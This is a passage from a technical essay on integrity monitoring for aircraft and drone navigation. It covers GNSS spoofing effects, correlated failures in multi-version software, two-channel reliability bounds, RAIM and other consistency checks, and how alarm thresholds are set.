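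If a false position places an aircraft near high ground, the terrain warning sounds even when there is no terrain nearby. In *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, Clausnitzer (2024) explains for the FAA that the warning can repeat and that the crew cannot mute it or turn it down. Pilots must either ignore it or carry out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre, and Clausnitzer lists workload and desensitisation among the consequences. In July 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported that some pilots had responded to false warnings with rapid, uncoordinated climbs, which in busy airspace could take them towards aircraft just above. According to Murphy, a European task force has since named false terrain alerts the most severe cockpit threat from interference.

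Desensitisation may be the more lasting harm, because a crew that has heard ten false warnings could hesitate at a real one. The same fault could also suppress a real warning. If the false position were over the sea, the forward-looking function would find no mountain to warn about.

The guidance mostly asks crews to do the cross-checking themselves. EASA's July 2024 bulletin, *SIB 2022-02R3*, ranks spoofing as a greater risk than jamming because crews find it harder to detect. The FAA updated its interference guide in 2026. Ryan's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the guide now lists time shifts, position disagreements and false terrain warnings as signs of interference. The guide tells pilots to compare with sources that do not use satellites, to use an independent time reference and, after a suspected event, to favour approaches based on ground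 beacons. EASA (2026) announced a further revision on 3 July, with standard phrases for pilots and controllers.

EASA's revised bulletin, *SIB 2022-02R4*, still states that no specific crew alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Boeing's engineers are working on more robust terrain warning software and receivers. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase programme guided by the logged symptoms. Until such updates arrive, the cockpit's independent monitor is largely the pilot, who can notice, for example, that the ground speed reads zero while the airspeed does not.

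### Twenty-seven programs

Both cases involved shared data, but separate teams writing separate code might at least make different programming mistakes. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case once in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, it had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program. In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million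 more cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, 100 standard deviations above the prediction. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Common failures occurred both within and across the two universities.

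The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered the case where the angle is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common errors. Two programs could also fail together through faults that looked unrelated, because some inputs were hard to handle correctly.

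A later model by Littlewood and Miller puts this last point into a formula. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the chances that programs A and B fail on a given input, so that they vary with the input's difficulty. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average failure probabilities. Say that 1% of situations are hard, that each program fails in a tenth of those, and that neither fails otherwise. Each has an average failure probability of 0.001. The chance that both fail is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the figure for independence. A navigation monitor faces the same problem if fog, glare or a street of tall buildings is hard for both sides.

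The experiment drew angry criticism. Algirdas Avizienis, who had promoted the multi-version method, argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had lower failure rates than those in the critics' published experiments. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a process close to the one the critics recommended, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their own result concerned one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines.

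Diversity still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been close to one in a million, so a designer who multiplied the probabilities would have been too optimistic by a factor of nearly 40. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates the most demanding systems require.

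Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting again with writing many versions of a program, now that language models can write them. Versions from a single model share its training data, which is another reason they could fail together.

### A complex channel and a simple one

If two complex programs tend to fail on the same inputs, it may be better to make the second one very simple. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives this idea a mathematical basis. Its starting point is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired, does much less, and might have no design faults.

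Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. For A, $p_A$ is the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For B, $p_B$ is the probability that it is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would ever fail. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. That gives

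$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, although it was not for the 27 programs. Whether B contains a fault depends on its design and does not change from one demand to the next. So once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are given, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that a particular demand is hard for A.

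In practice nobody knows the two numbers, and doubts about them may be connected. If A fails in testing because someone misunderstood the requirements, B looks less trustworthy too. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $C$ for causes common to both channels, and assume that the system then certainly fails:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates when no common cause is present. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If engineers improve both channels to $10^{-4}$, the product drops to $10^{-8}$, but the bound stays at about $10^{-5}$ because, as in the 1% example, common causes limit how low it can go.

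A navigation monitor usually cannot take over from the estimator. It can only raise an alarm, and for that arrangement the bound on the rate of undetected failures becomes

$$M_1 + F_A \times P_{B}$$

where $F_A$ is the failure rate of the main channel, $P_B$ is now the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and $M_1$ is the rate of failures due to mechanisms that the two share, such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to make $M_1$ small. That is a reasonable hope for a fuel system. For a drone whose estimator and monitor both depend on the same satellites it looks optimistic, and then even a flawless monitor leaves most of $M_1$ in place.

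The argument is also limited because a "perfect" monitor is only guaranteed to evaluate the property its designers chose correctly, and that property may be a poor sign of danger. In May 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, was in a series of stalls. A monitor on board was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. It reset the bus, and the pilots' displays went blank in the middle of the recovery. The monitor met its requirements, but the roll rates were real. Similarly, a program that compares a position estimate with a noisy camera fix can be free of bugs and still miss faults, because noise sometimes hides them.

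An alarm also needs an independent path to whoever must act on it. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfers between tanks. The one judged healthier had control, but a fault blocked its commands. A separate computer measured fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning system passed on that alarm only if both transfer computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the transfer computers had more sensor data and could judge the levels better. The investigators recommended that the separate alarm always get through.

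### Should the monitor keep a sensor to itself?

The A340's designers made a valid point that also applies to navigation. Each good sensor an estimator uses makes it more accurate, so reserving one for the monitor reduces accuracy on every ordinary flight in exchange for protection on the rare flight when something goes wrong.

How much it costs depends on which sensor the designer withholds. Take a drone with a satellite receiver whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m and a camera system with 2 m. If the errors are independent, the best combination of the two has a variance of

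$$P = \frac{1}{1/0.5^2 + 1/2^2} = 0.235\ \text{m}^2$$

or a standard deviation of 0.49 m. Now let the receiver develop a 10 m fault. The table compares four arrangements for a single moment, with no memory of earlier measurements.

| Estimate uses | Monitor compares it with | Normal standard deviation | Error caused by the fault | Size of the gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Receiver, treated as independent | 0.49 m | 9.4 m | 0.8 |
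| Both | Receiver, with the correlation modelled | 0.49 m | 9.4 m | 4.9 |
| Receiver | Camera | 0.50 m | 10 m | 4.9 |
| Camera | Receiver | 2.0 m | 0 m | 4.9 |

Withholding the camera makes the estimate only 3% less precise, and the fault stands out at nearly five standard deviations. A rough sensor is often good enough for a monitor, which needs to catch errors near the alert limit, not errors of half a metre. The objection to withholding a sensor is stronger when the two sensors are equally good, because withholding one then raises the standard deviation by 41%. It is also stronger when the drone needs the camera to navigate during gaps in satellite reception. The estimator could use the camera during those gaps, but the drone would then be flying unmonitored.

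A duplicate sensor gives the monitor its own measurements without taking a sensor away from the estimator. A second receiver used only by the monitor catches a hardware fault in the first, but adds some weight, power consumption and cost. It doesn't help against spoofing or a reflection that reaches both antennas.

Another reply is to use the sensor in both the estimator and the monitor and account for the overlap. The definition of independent evidence allows this if the monitor gets its own raw copy of the sensor data. The estimate then contains part of the sensor's error, so the two are correlated, and the variance of the gap between them is $R - P$ instead of $R + P$, where $R$ is the sensor's own variance. RAIM similarly uses the same satellites for both the position and the check. The first two rows of the table show the effect of modelling this correlation. If the monitor ignores it,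 the 0.6 m gap looks like ordinary noise, because the estimate has moved almost all the way to the receiver's reading.

In theory, nothing is lost with the correct formula. But $R - P$ is $0.250 - 0.235$, a difference so small that if the filter overstated $P$ by just over 6%, the computed variance of the gap would be negative. Few covariances are that accurate after tuning. Comparing the raw receiver fix with the raw camera fix is safer, because it gives the same 4.9 standard deviations without using $P$. That comparison shows a conflict but not which sensor caused it, so the monitor would still have to work out whether the estimate remains usable.

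The designer can also withhold a sensor from the estimator at intervals, then compare the resulting estimate with the sensor's readings. This suits slow drifts, but the sensor's past errors take time to fade from the estimate. In a filter with a gain of 0.1 and one correction per second, 35% of an old error remains after ten seconds and 1% after 44 seconds. Bias estimates that the sensor helped to set can last much longer. Periodic withholding therefore cannot be the main protection when the time-to-alert is six seconds.

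For most vehicles with two sensors that rely on different physical signals, the sensible default is to reserve the weaker one for the monitor. If the estimator needs both, the monitor should receive the raw readings from each, taken before any gating, bias correction or change of coordinates.

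## What can the monitor check the estimate against?

Many vehicles have no spare sensor for the monitor, and a spare sensor would not catch every fault. Designers therefore use several kinds of check, often in combination. The checks below are ordered roughly from the one that shares least with the estimator to the one that shares most.

### A withheld sensor

Suppose the estimator reports a position $\hat{x}$ with variance $P$, and a reference sensor that it never uses reports $y$ with variance $R$. The monitor divides the gap between them by the spread that the gap should have when both are healthy:

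$$t = \frac{y - \hat{x}}{\sqrt{P + R - 2C}}$$

$C$ measures how strongly the two errors move together, and it is zero when they are independent. (If the estimator did use the sensor, and weighted it optimally, $C$ would equal $P$, which gives the variance $R - P$ from the previous section.)

$C$ can differ from zero even when the estimator never uses the reference. Suppose a drone's estimator and its reference camera both rely on one map, whose position error has a standard deviation of 1.5 m. The estimator adds 0.5 m of its own error and the camera adds 2 m. Then $P$ is 2.5 m², $R$ is 6.25 m² and $C$ is 2.25 m², so the gap should have a standard deviation of 2.06 m. A designer who forgot $C$ would calculate 2.96 m. An 8 m fault in the estimator would then look like 2.7 standard deviations instead of 3.9, and could be mistaken for noise. Including $C$ corrects the calculation but does not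 let the monitor detect the map error, because a map that is 8 m out shifts both positions by 8 m and leaves the gap unchanged.

A test on one gap at a time works for sudden faults. For slow ones the monitor can accumulate evidence, and Sun and Gebre-Egziabher (2021), in *Air data fault detection and isolation for small UAS*, list several standard ways to do it. One is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

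$$g_k = \max(0,\; g_{k-1} + t_k - \nu), \qquad \text{alarm if } g_k > h$$

The designer chooses $\nu$, the amount of disagreement to ignore at each step, and the limit $h$. With $\nu = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a steady gap of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the sum at each step, so the sum reaches the limit after about ten steps, although no single step would look unusual. A second sum with the sign reversed covers negative gaps. Sun and Gebre-Egziabher note that CUSUM needs tuning by hand. This tuning needs care partly because the estimator's errors persist from step to step, so a run of ordinary error can also build up the sum.

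A sensor withheld from the estimator can reveal almost any large error in the estimate, including errors from causes that nobody anticipated. The sensor's noise limits how small an error it can reveal. A camera with 2 m of noise can't protect a car with a lateral alert limit of 0.57 m, however good the statistics are. The check also raises false alarms when the withheld sensor fails.

### Ground stations at surveyed positions

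A ground station's true position is known, unlike a vehicle's, because surveyors have measured where its antenna stands. Satellite augmentation systems such as EGNOS and its American counterpart, WAAS, depend on this. According to the textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, WAAS has 38 reference stations that send raw measurements to master stations once a second. Each station has three receivers, each with its own antenna and atomic clock.

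For satellite $i$ and station $j$, the comparison is in essence

$$r_{ij} = \rho_{ij} - \lVert s_i - a_j \rVert - (\text{clock and atmospheric terms})$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the measured distance, $s_i$ the satellite's position according to its broadcast data and the WAAS corrections, and $a_j$ the surveyed position of the antenna. If two of the three receivers at any station exceed their thresholds, WAAS declares the satellite unusable. Otherwise it picks the smallest of fourteen preset error bounds that meets the required probability, and broadcasts it. As a last check, it computes each station's position from the corrected signals and compares the result with the survey.

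The same system also uses a large Kalman filter to calculate the corrections that aircraft apply, so it could introduce errors of its own. The designers treat the filter as untrusted because, despite its excellent record, it is so complex that nobody has exhaustively analysed how it could fail. A much simpler safety processor screens the raw data again and decides what is sent to aircraft. This resembles the division between the complex and simple channels at Sizewell B.

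The chapter lists five faults in GPS clock or orbit data since 2008. One clock jumped by 20 m, two clocks drifted by about a metre a minute for roughly an hour, and two satellites broadcast wrong orbits, one by about 10 m and the other by over 400 m. When the faults occurred in view of WAAS, it corrected the smaller ones and warned users about those too large to correct. A metre a minute is 1.7 cm a second, close to the drift that the innovation test missed in the worked example. The stations can detect such a drift because their surveyed positions don't shift with the satellite's errors.

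GPS satellites can also carry warnings in their own navigation messages, but identifying and broadcasting a failure may take about an hour on average, or less based on recent data, according to *Opportunistic Autonomous Integrity Monitoring for Enhanced UAV Safety* by Khalife, Maaref and Kassas. WAAS has six seconds to issue a warning.

The stations check the signals, not the vehicle's estimate. They do not detect a reflection from a building beside the drone, a spoofer in the next valley or an error in the estimator's attitude. Reflections cause little trouble for an aircraft in open sky, but they are a problem for a drone between buildings.

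The network costs money, and users also lose some availability. In the last three months of 2025, according to the FAA, the 200-foot approach service was available 100% of the time in Atlanta but 98.9% in Barrow, in the far north of Alaska. Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary April 2026* (2026) analysed a day of disturbed conditions when the horizontal protection level of India's system rose from its usual range of 10 to 30 m to peaks of nearly 75 m. An approach with a horizontal alert limit of 40 m would have been unavailable at those peaks.

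### A second estimator, and a third

Instead of reserving one sensor, a designer can divide the sensors into two groups and run an estimator on each. The test statistic is the same as for a withheld sensor, with the second estimate's variance in place of $R$. A second estimator can keep producing estimates during gaps in its measurements and can supply velocity and attitude. In practice, the two estimators often share something, most commonly the inertial unit.

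Two estimators can show that something is wrong but not which of them is wrong. The gap between them is the difference of their errors:

$$\hat{x}_1 - \hat{x}_2 = e_2 - e_1$$

A 10 m gap between two values could come from an error of 10 m in the second, an error of −10 m in the first, or errors of 5 m in the second and −5 m in the first. All three cases produce the same gap, so further processing of the gap cannot tell them apart.

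*A Framework for Integrity Monitoring for Positioning Through Graph-Based SLAM Optimization* (Bekkers and Engwerda, 2026) describes a simulation in which a vehicle drove a loop using a camera and satellite positions, and the satellite positions gradually drifted sideways. The two sources visibly disagreed well before the end of the loop, but the monitor could not determine which was wrong. Then the vehicle recognised its starting point, which gave a third piece of evidence that contradicted the satellite positions. Bekkers and Engwerda conclude only "with some certainty" that the satellite positions were wrong, because camera drift combined with a mistaken recognition could have looked the same. A vehicle that needs a warning within seconds also can't wait until it passes a familiar place.

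With three estimators, the monitor can use voting to exclude one that disagrees with the other two. Suppose they put the system at 100, 101 and 110 m along the street, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 1 m. The difference between any two should then have a standard deviation of 1.4 m. The first two differ by 0.7 standard deviations, but the third differs from them by 7.1 and 6.4. If at most one estimator has failed, it is probably the third. But if the first two both use satellite positions and someone is spoofing the satellites, voting will exclude the only sound estimate. The three receivers at each WAAS station have the same weakness. According to the chapter, voting removes large disturbances that affect each receiver differently, so a disturbance that affected all three alike would remain.

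Sun and Gebre-Egziabher give each of two estimators its own fault test, so the drone doesn't need a third. They wanted to protect small drones from a blocked pitot tube, the probe that measures airspeed. Cheap pitot tubes cost 10 to 20 dollars and have no heating, so water can block them in rain or fog. Each estimator has its own pitot tube, but both use the same inertial unit and satellite receiver. If one estimator fails its test, the drone uses the other and raises an alarm. If both fail, it ends the mission and lands.

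This design is cheaper than triplication, but identifying the fault now depends on self-tests, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Sun and Gebre-Egziabher also acknowledge that the same rain shower could block both tubes, and they leave that case to future work.

Adding sources helps if they fail for different reasons. *An Integrity Assessment Framework for Multi-modal Vehicle Localization* (Balakrishnan, Rodriguez Florez and Reynaud, 2019) assesses several sources of location data on a car by their consistency with one another. Three sources make three pairs to compare, and five make ten. Every pair needs its own value of $C$. Each extra estimator also takes computing time and usually requires another sensor.

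### Physical limits and maps

Some estimates are impossible whatever the sensors report. A monitor can check them with simple inequalities, such as

$$\lVert \hat{x}_k - \hat{x}_{k-1} \rVert \le v_{\max}\,\Delta t + m_1, \qquad \hat{h} \ge T(\hat{x}) - m_2$$

The first test limits how far the vehicle can have moved in one time step. The second test requires the estimated height $\hat{h}$ to be above the ground height $T$ on a terrain map. The margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ allow for normal error. Schiaparelli's estimated altitude would have failed both tests.

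For a drone with a top speed of 20 m/s, one estimate per second and a margin of 3 m, the speed test catches a jump of more than 23 m if the drone is hovering. If the drone is already flying at top speed, a jump of just over 3 m in the direction of flight triggers the test. A drift of 2 cm/s never does. The test can also raise an alarm when an estimator that has been wrong for minutes resets to the correct position, because the correction makes the estimate jump.

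The monitor can similarly check the estimate against a map of buildings. In a street 20 m wide, an estimated position that starts on the centre line and drifts sideways enters a wall after 10 m, but one that drifts along the street can go a whole block without contradicting the map.

Terrain also makes the check harder because the expected ground height depends on horizontal position. If that position is uncertain by 5 m on a 30-degree slope, the ground height is uncertain by 2.9 m, and the margin must grow to cover this. At a cliff, the margin must be as large as the cliff's height, which would have been about 3 km at HAKUTO-R's crater rim.

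Maps also become outdated. Even the surveyed antenna positions of WAAS can shift because of continental drift, earthquakes, or ground sinking as water is pumped out, so the system keeps checking them. A city map won't show a crane that went up last week. If the estimator also uses the map, for example by moving every position onto the nearest road, a test of whether the car is on a road will always pass.

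These checks need almost no computing time, and a clear violation is strong evidence of a fault. Satellite receivers already use a version of them when they compare each satellite's position, calculated from its detailed orbit data, with a coarser almanac to confirm that they are tracking the right satellite. The hard part is setting limits that real motion never exceeds. On the A300, real motion exceeded the monitor's limit of 40 degrees per second.

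### More measurements than unknowns

RAIM, the consistency check inside satellite receivers, requires no second sensor because a receiver often has more measurements than it needs. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) illustrates the test with three measurements of a single quantity.

Suppose three beacons measure a vehicle's position along a street, each with 1 m of noise, and give 100.4, 99.1 and 100.5 m. The least-squares estimate is the value that minimises the sum of squared differences, which here is the average, 100.0 m. The differences that remain, called *residuals*, are 0.4, −0.9 and 0.5 m. The test statistic is the sum of their squares:

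$$q^2 = 0.4^2 + 0.9^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.22$$

Without a fault, $q^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (three measurements minus one unknown). It should exceed 9.21 only 1% of the time. Here it is below that threshold, so these measurements pass.

Now let the third beacon read 6 m too far, giving 106.5 m. The average moves to 102.0 m, the residuals become −1.6, −2.9 and 4.5 m, and $q^2$ rises to 31.2. The monitor raises an alarm. To find the culprit, it leaves out one measurement at a time and repeats the test with the other two, for which the 1% limit is 6.63:

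| Left out | Estimate from the other two | $q^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First beacon | 102.8 m | 27.4 |
| Second beacon | 103.45 m | 18.6 |
| Third beacon | 99.75 m | 0.8 |

Only the set without the third beacon is consistent, so the monitor excludes that beacon.

This is closely related to withholding a sensor. The first two beacons predict 99.75 m and the third reads 106.5 m, a gap of 6.75 m. The third has a weight of one third in the full average, so leaving it out changes the estimate by a third of the gap, or 2.25 m, from 102.0 m to 99.75 m. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) proves this identity for any number of measurements left out together. It connects the residuals to *solution separation*, a method that directly compares estimates made with and without some of the measurements and is useful for computing error bounds.

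For the general case, write the measurements as $z = Hx + v + f$, where $H$ describes the geometry, $v$ is the noise, scaled to unit variance, and $f$ is the fault. Then

$$\hat{x} = (H^{\mathsf T}H)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}z, \qquad r = z - H\hat{x}, \qquad q^2 = r^{\mathsf T}r$$

With $n$ measurements and $m$ unknowns, $q^2$ has $n - m$ degrees of freedom. A fault shifts its distribution upwards by

$$\lambda^2 = f^{\mathsf T}\big(I - H(H^{\mathsf T}H)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}\big)f$$

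For the 6 m fault in one beacon, $\lambda^2$ is 24. If all three beacons read 6 m too far, the estimate is 6 m wrong, but the residuals are the same as without a fault, so $\lambda^2$ is zero. The test can't detect any combination of faults that looks like a real change of position, so it gives little protection against spoofing.

When two beacons are faulty, the monitor can make the estimate worse than if it had detected nothing. If the first and third beacons both read 6 m too far, $q^2$ is 36 and the alarm sounds. But the two faulty readings agree almost perfectly, so the monitor excludes the healthy beacon and the estimate moves to 106.45 m. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) notes that the classic RAIM algorithms assumed at most one faulty measurement, and that later work extended them to several.

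A satellite receiver has to estimate its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs five satellites to detect a single fault and six to exclude the faulty one. Joerger and Pervan estimate that one satellite constellation provides about five to ten measurements and that four together could provide 25 to 35. The extra measurements make the test stronger, but they also make it more likely that at least one satellite is faulty and that an alarm interrupts the flight. Exclusion lets the flight continue but raises the integrity risk, because the monitor might exclude the wrong satellite.

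The mathematics works wherever measurements outnumber unknowns. *Towards Reliable UAV-Enabled Positioning in Mountainous Environments* (2020) applies it to distances in a drone-based positioning system. For cameras, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) applies it to known points in an image, each providing two coordinates. Four such points give eight measurements for the six unknowns of position and attitude, leaving two degrees of freedom. The paper warns that a fault may remain even when the test passes, and may push the error beyond the alert limit.

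In images, the largest group of measurements that agree may be the wrong one. Bekkers and Engwerda kept a camera still while a sheet of paper with markers moved upwards in front of it. A common filtering method, which searches for the largest set of image points that fit a single motion, selected the points on the paper and calculated that the camera had moved 7.5 cm. When Bekkers and Engwerda reran the method on the rejected points, the result was 2 cm, much closer to the true value of zero.

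Signals from a different source can strengthen the test. Khalife and colleagues flew a drone for four minutes while it recorded GPS and the signals of 11 mobile-phone transmitters. Afterwards they added a 10 m error to the distances from two GPS satellites for one minute of the recording. The test did not detect the faults with GPS alone. Adding the phone signals raised the threshold but raised the test statistic more, and the monitor detected and excluded the faults. Khalife and colleagues caution against generalising from one flight with artificial faults. In their simulation with only two transmitters, some dangerous errors went undetected.

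The residual test requires little beyond the measurements themselves. Its evidence is only as independent as the measurements are of each other, so the designer has to consider what could corrupt several of them at once.

### The estimator's output alone

A monitor may have only the estimator's published output to check. Engineers can often tell from a plot of that output that an estimate is about to fail, even without knowing how the software works. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this ability, developed at ETH Zurich.

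They first looked at the obvious alternative, the estimator's own covariances. On a flight with accurate reference positions, they made the camera-based estimator RoVIO fail by moving fast enough to blur the images and by flying towards featureless surfaces. If the covariances had been accurate, the true position would almost always have stayed within three reported standard deviations of the estimate. It mostly did along one axis, but along the other two it left those bounds after about 60 and 120 seconds, as the estimate first drifted and then diverged.

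Lanegger and colleagues trace such overconfidence to noise settings tuned for performance and to inertial biases that act as a "dumping ground" for unexplained errors. A second estimator, the laser-based DLIO, doesn't output a covariance.

The proposed signal is jitter in the estimated velocity. All the estimators in the study combine inertial measurements with another sensor. When the two disagree, the estimate tends to jump back and forth between them, faster than the drone itself can move. The monitor takes the last second of velocity estimates and calculates their power spectrum $\hat{S}(f)$, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. It then adds up the power above a cut-off frequency:

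$$P_{\text{high}} = \sum_{f_k \ge f_{\text{co}}} \hat{S}(f_k)\,\Delta f$$

If $P_{\text{high}}$ exceeds a threshold, the monitor marks the estimate as faulty. Most of the power from real motion was below 3 Hz. Lanegger and colleagues also tried measures of the spectrum's shape, such as its width and irregularity, but only the power clearly separated healthy estimates from faulty ones.

The main evaluation used 23 minutes of outdoor flight recorded on a drone with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar. The drone ran three estimators, one for each sensor. The estimators failed because of changing light, fast motion, vibrating sensor mounts, overloaded onboard computing and moving objects.

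No accurate reference was available outdoors, so Lanegger and colleagues compared the estimators with each other in 0.1-second windows. When at least two agreed on the velocity to within 0.2 m/s, the researchers labelled those two healthy, and they labelled the third faulty if it differed from both by more than that. Where several estimators had clearly drifted, they labelled the data by hand. This gave about 17 minutes of healthy estimates and 1.5 minutes of faulty ones.

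In these results, precision is the share of alarms that were correct:

| Estimator | Cut-off frequency | Labelled failures detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser (DLIO) | 25 Hz | 58% | 84% |
| Camera (RoVIO) | 10 Hz | 60% | 71% |
| Radar (RIO) | 25 Hz | 51% | 61% |
| All three, one common setting | 4 Hz | 50% | 78% |

(The paper's abstract gives the ranges as 51% to 58% detected, at 60% to 84% precision, which leaves out the camera system's 60%.)

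The method also works without recorded failures, which is useful because healthy data are easy to collect. When Lanegger and colleagues chose the settings using only healthy flight data, and allowed 1.5% of that data to exceed the threshold, the test detected 56.5% of the laser estimator's failures at 86% precision. However, precision depends on how common failures are. If only 1% of the windows were faulty, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 28%.

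If two estimators shared an error, the method would label both healthy, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well it detects common-cause faults. The 2 cm/s drift in the earlier example is also too small to be labeled a failure, since it is only a tenth of the disagreement required. The drone flew slowly, averaging 0.14 m/s in the healthy data, and faster flight adds power at higher frequencies even when the estimate is good.

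The flight with accurate reference positions provides a separate check. The test classified 85% of the data from that flight correctly. The power rose both when RoVIO drifted and when it diverged. It also rose around take-off, when the estimate was still accurate, probably because the bias estimates had not settled. The 85% is less convincing if most of the flight was healthy, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would also score well.

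Lanegger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth drift and complete sensor dropouts often leave little high-frequency signal. RoVIO tends to fail gradually, and the test caught only 45% of its failures when the settings came from healthy data alone.

The method needs no access to the estimator's sensors, equations or covariance, so it is easy to add to almost any estimator that includes an inertial unit. But the velocity it analyses comes from the estimator itself, so the test uses no independent evidence. If an estimator smoothly follows a drifting sensor, its velocity is smooth but wrong, and the test passes. Running the test in separate software on a separate computer would protect it from crashes in the estimator's software, but would not give it any new information about where the drone is.

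This check makes sense as a lightweight addition to checks that use outside evidence. On its own, it missed at least 40% of the labelled failures, which is far too many for a monitor that must decide whether a drone may land.

| Check | Test statistic | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld sensor | Gap divided by its expected spread | Large errors from almost any cause, including slow drift | Shared errors; errors within the reference's noise | A sensor the estimator can't use |
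| Ground stations | Measured minus calculated distance to each satellite | Satellite clock and orbit faults; ionospheric disturbances | Reflections and spoofing near the vehicle; estimator faults | A ground network; wide bounds in disturbed conditions |
| Second or third estimator | Gap between each pair | A fault in one estimator; with three, also which one | Faults shared by the majority | Extra sensors and computing |
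| Physical limits and maps | Comparison with a fixed limit or map | Impossible jumps, speeds and positions | Any error that remains plausible | Current maps; carefully chosen limits |
| Residual test | Sum of squared residuals | A measurement that conflicts with the rest | Faults that agree with each other | More measurements than unknowns |
| Output alone | High-frequency power in the velocity | Failures that make the estimate jittery | Smooth drift; sensor dropouts | Many missed faults, but no extra hardware |

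## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Each of these checks produces a number, and a designer has to decide how large it can get before the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real faults but also stops more healthy vehicles.

### Two overlapping curves

Let $t$ again be the gap between the estimate and a withheld reference, in units of its expected spread. When neither is faulty and their errors are Gaussian, $t$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1. A fault moves the curve to a new centre $\mu$ without changing its width. The monitor raises an alarm when $|t|$ exceeds a threshold $T$.

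The probability of a false alarm in one test is the area under the healthy curve outside $\pm T$. The probability of a missed fault is the area under the shifted curve inside those limits:

$$P_{\mathrm{fa}} = 2Q(T), \qquad P_{\mathrm{md}} \approx \Phi(T - \mu)$$

Here $Q(T)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the right of $T$, and $\Phi(T)$ is the area to the left. As $T$ rises, $Q(T)$ shrinks and $\Phi(T)$ grows. *Integrity Monitoring for High-Precision Navigation in Multi-Fault Scenarios* (Weng, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the permitted false-alarm probability fixes the threshold and the permitted missed-fault probability then determines the smallest fault the monitor can reliably detect.

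The values in the table are for a six-sigma fault and a monitor that runs ten tests a second, assuming the tests are independent. The last column gives the chance that a single test misses the fault.

| Threshold | False alarms | Fault missed in one test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 1,640 per hour | 0.003% |
| 3 sigma | 97 per hour | 0.13% |
| 4 sigma | 2.3 per hour | 2.3% |
| 5 sigma | 1 per 48 hours | 16% |
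| 6 sigma | 1 per 14,000 hours | 50% |

ArduPilot's advice on its failsafe threshold describes the same trade in terms of needless landings and late reactions.

A different kind of test might do better on both counts. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson settled this in 1933 for the case where the healthy and faulty distributions are both known. Among all tests with a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, the one that misses the fewest faults raises an alarm when

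$$\frac{f_1(t)}{f_0(t)} > \eta$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the healthy and faulty densities and $\eta$ is set so that the false-alarm probability equals $\alpha$. For the two bell curves, the ratio is $\exp(\mu t - \mu^2/2)$. With a positive $\mu$ it rises steadily with $t$, so the best rule is simply a threshold on $t$. (If the fault could push the gap either way, no single rule is best for both directions, and the two-sided threshold is the usual compromise.)

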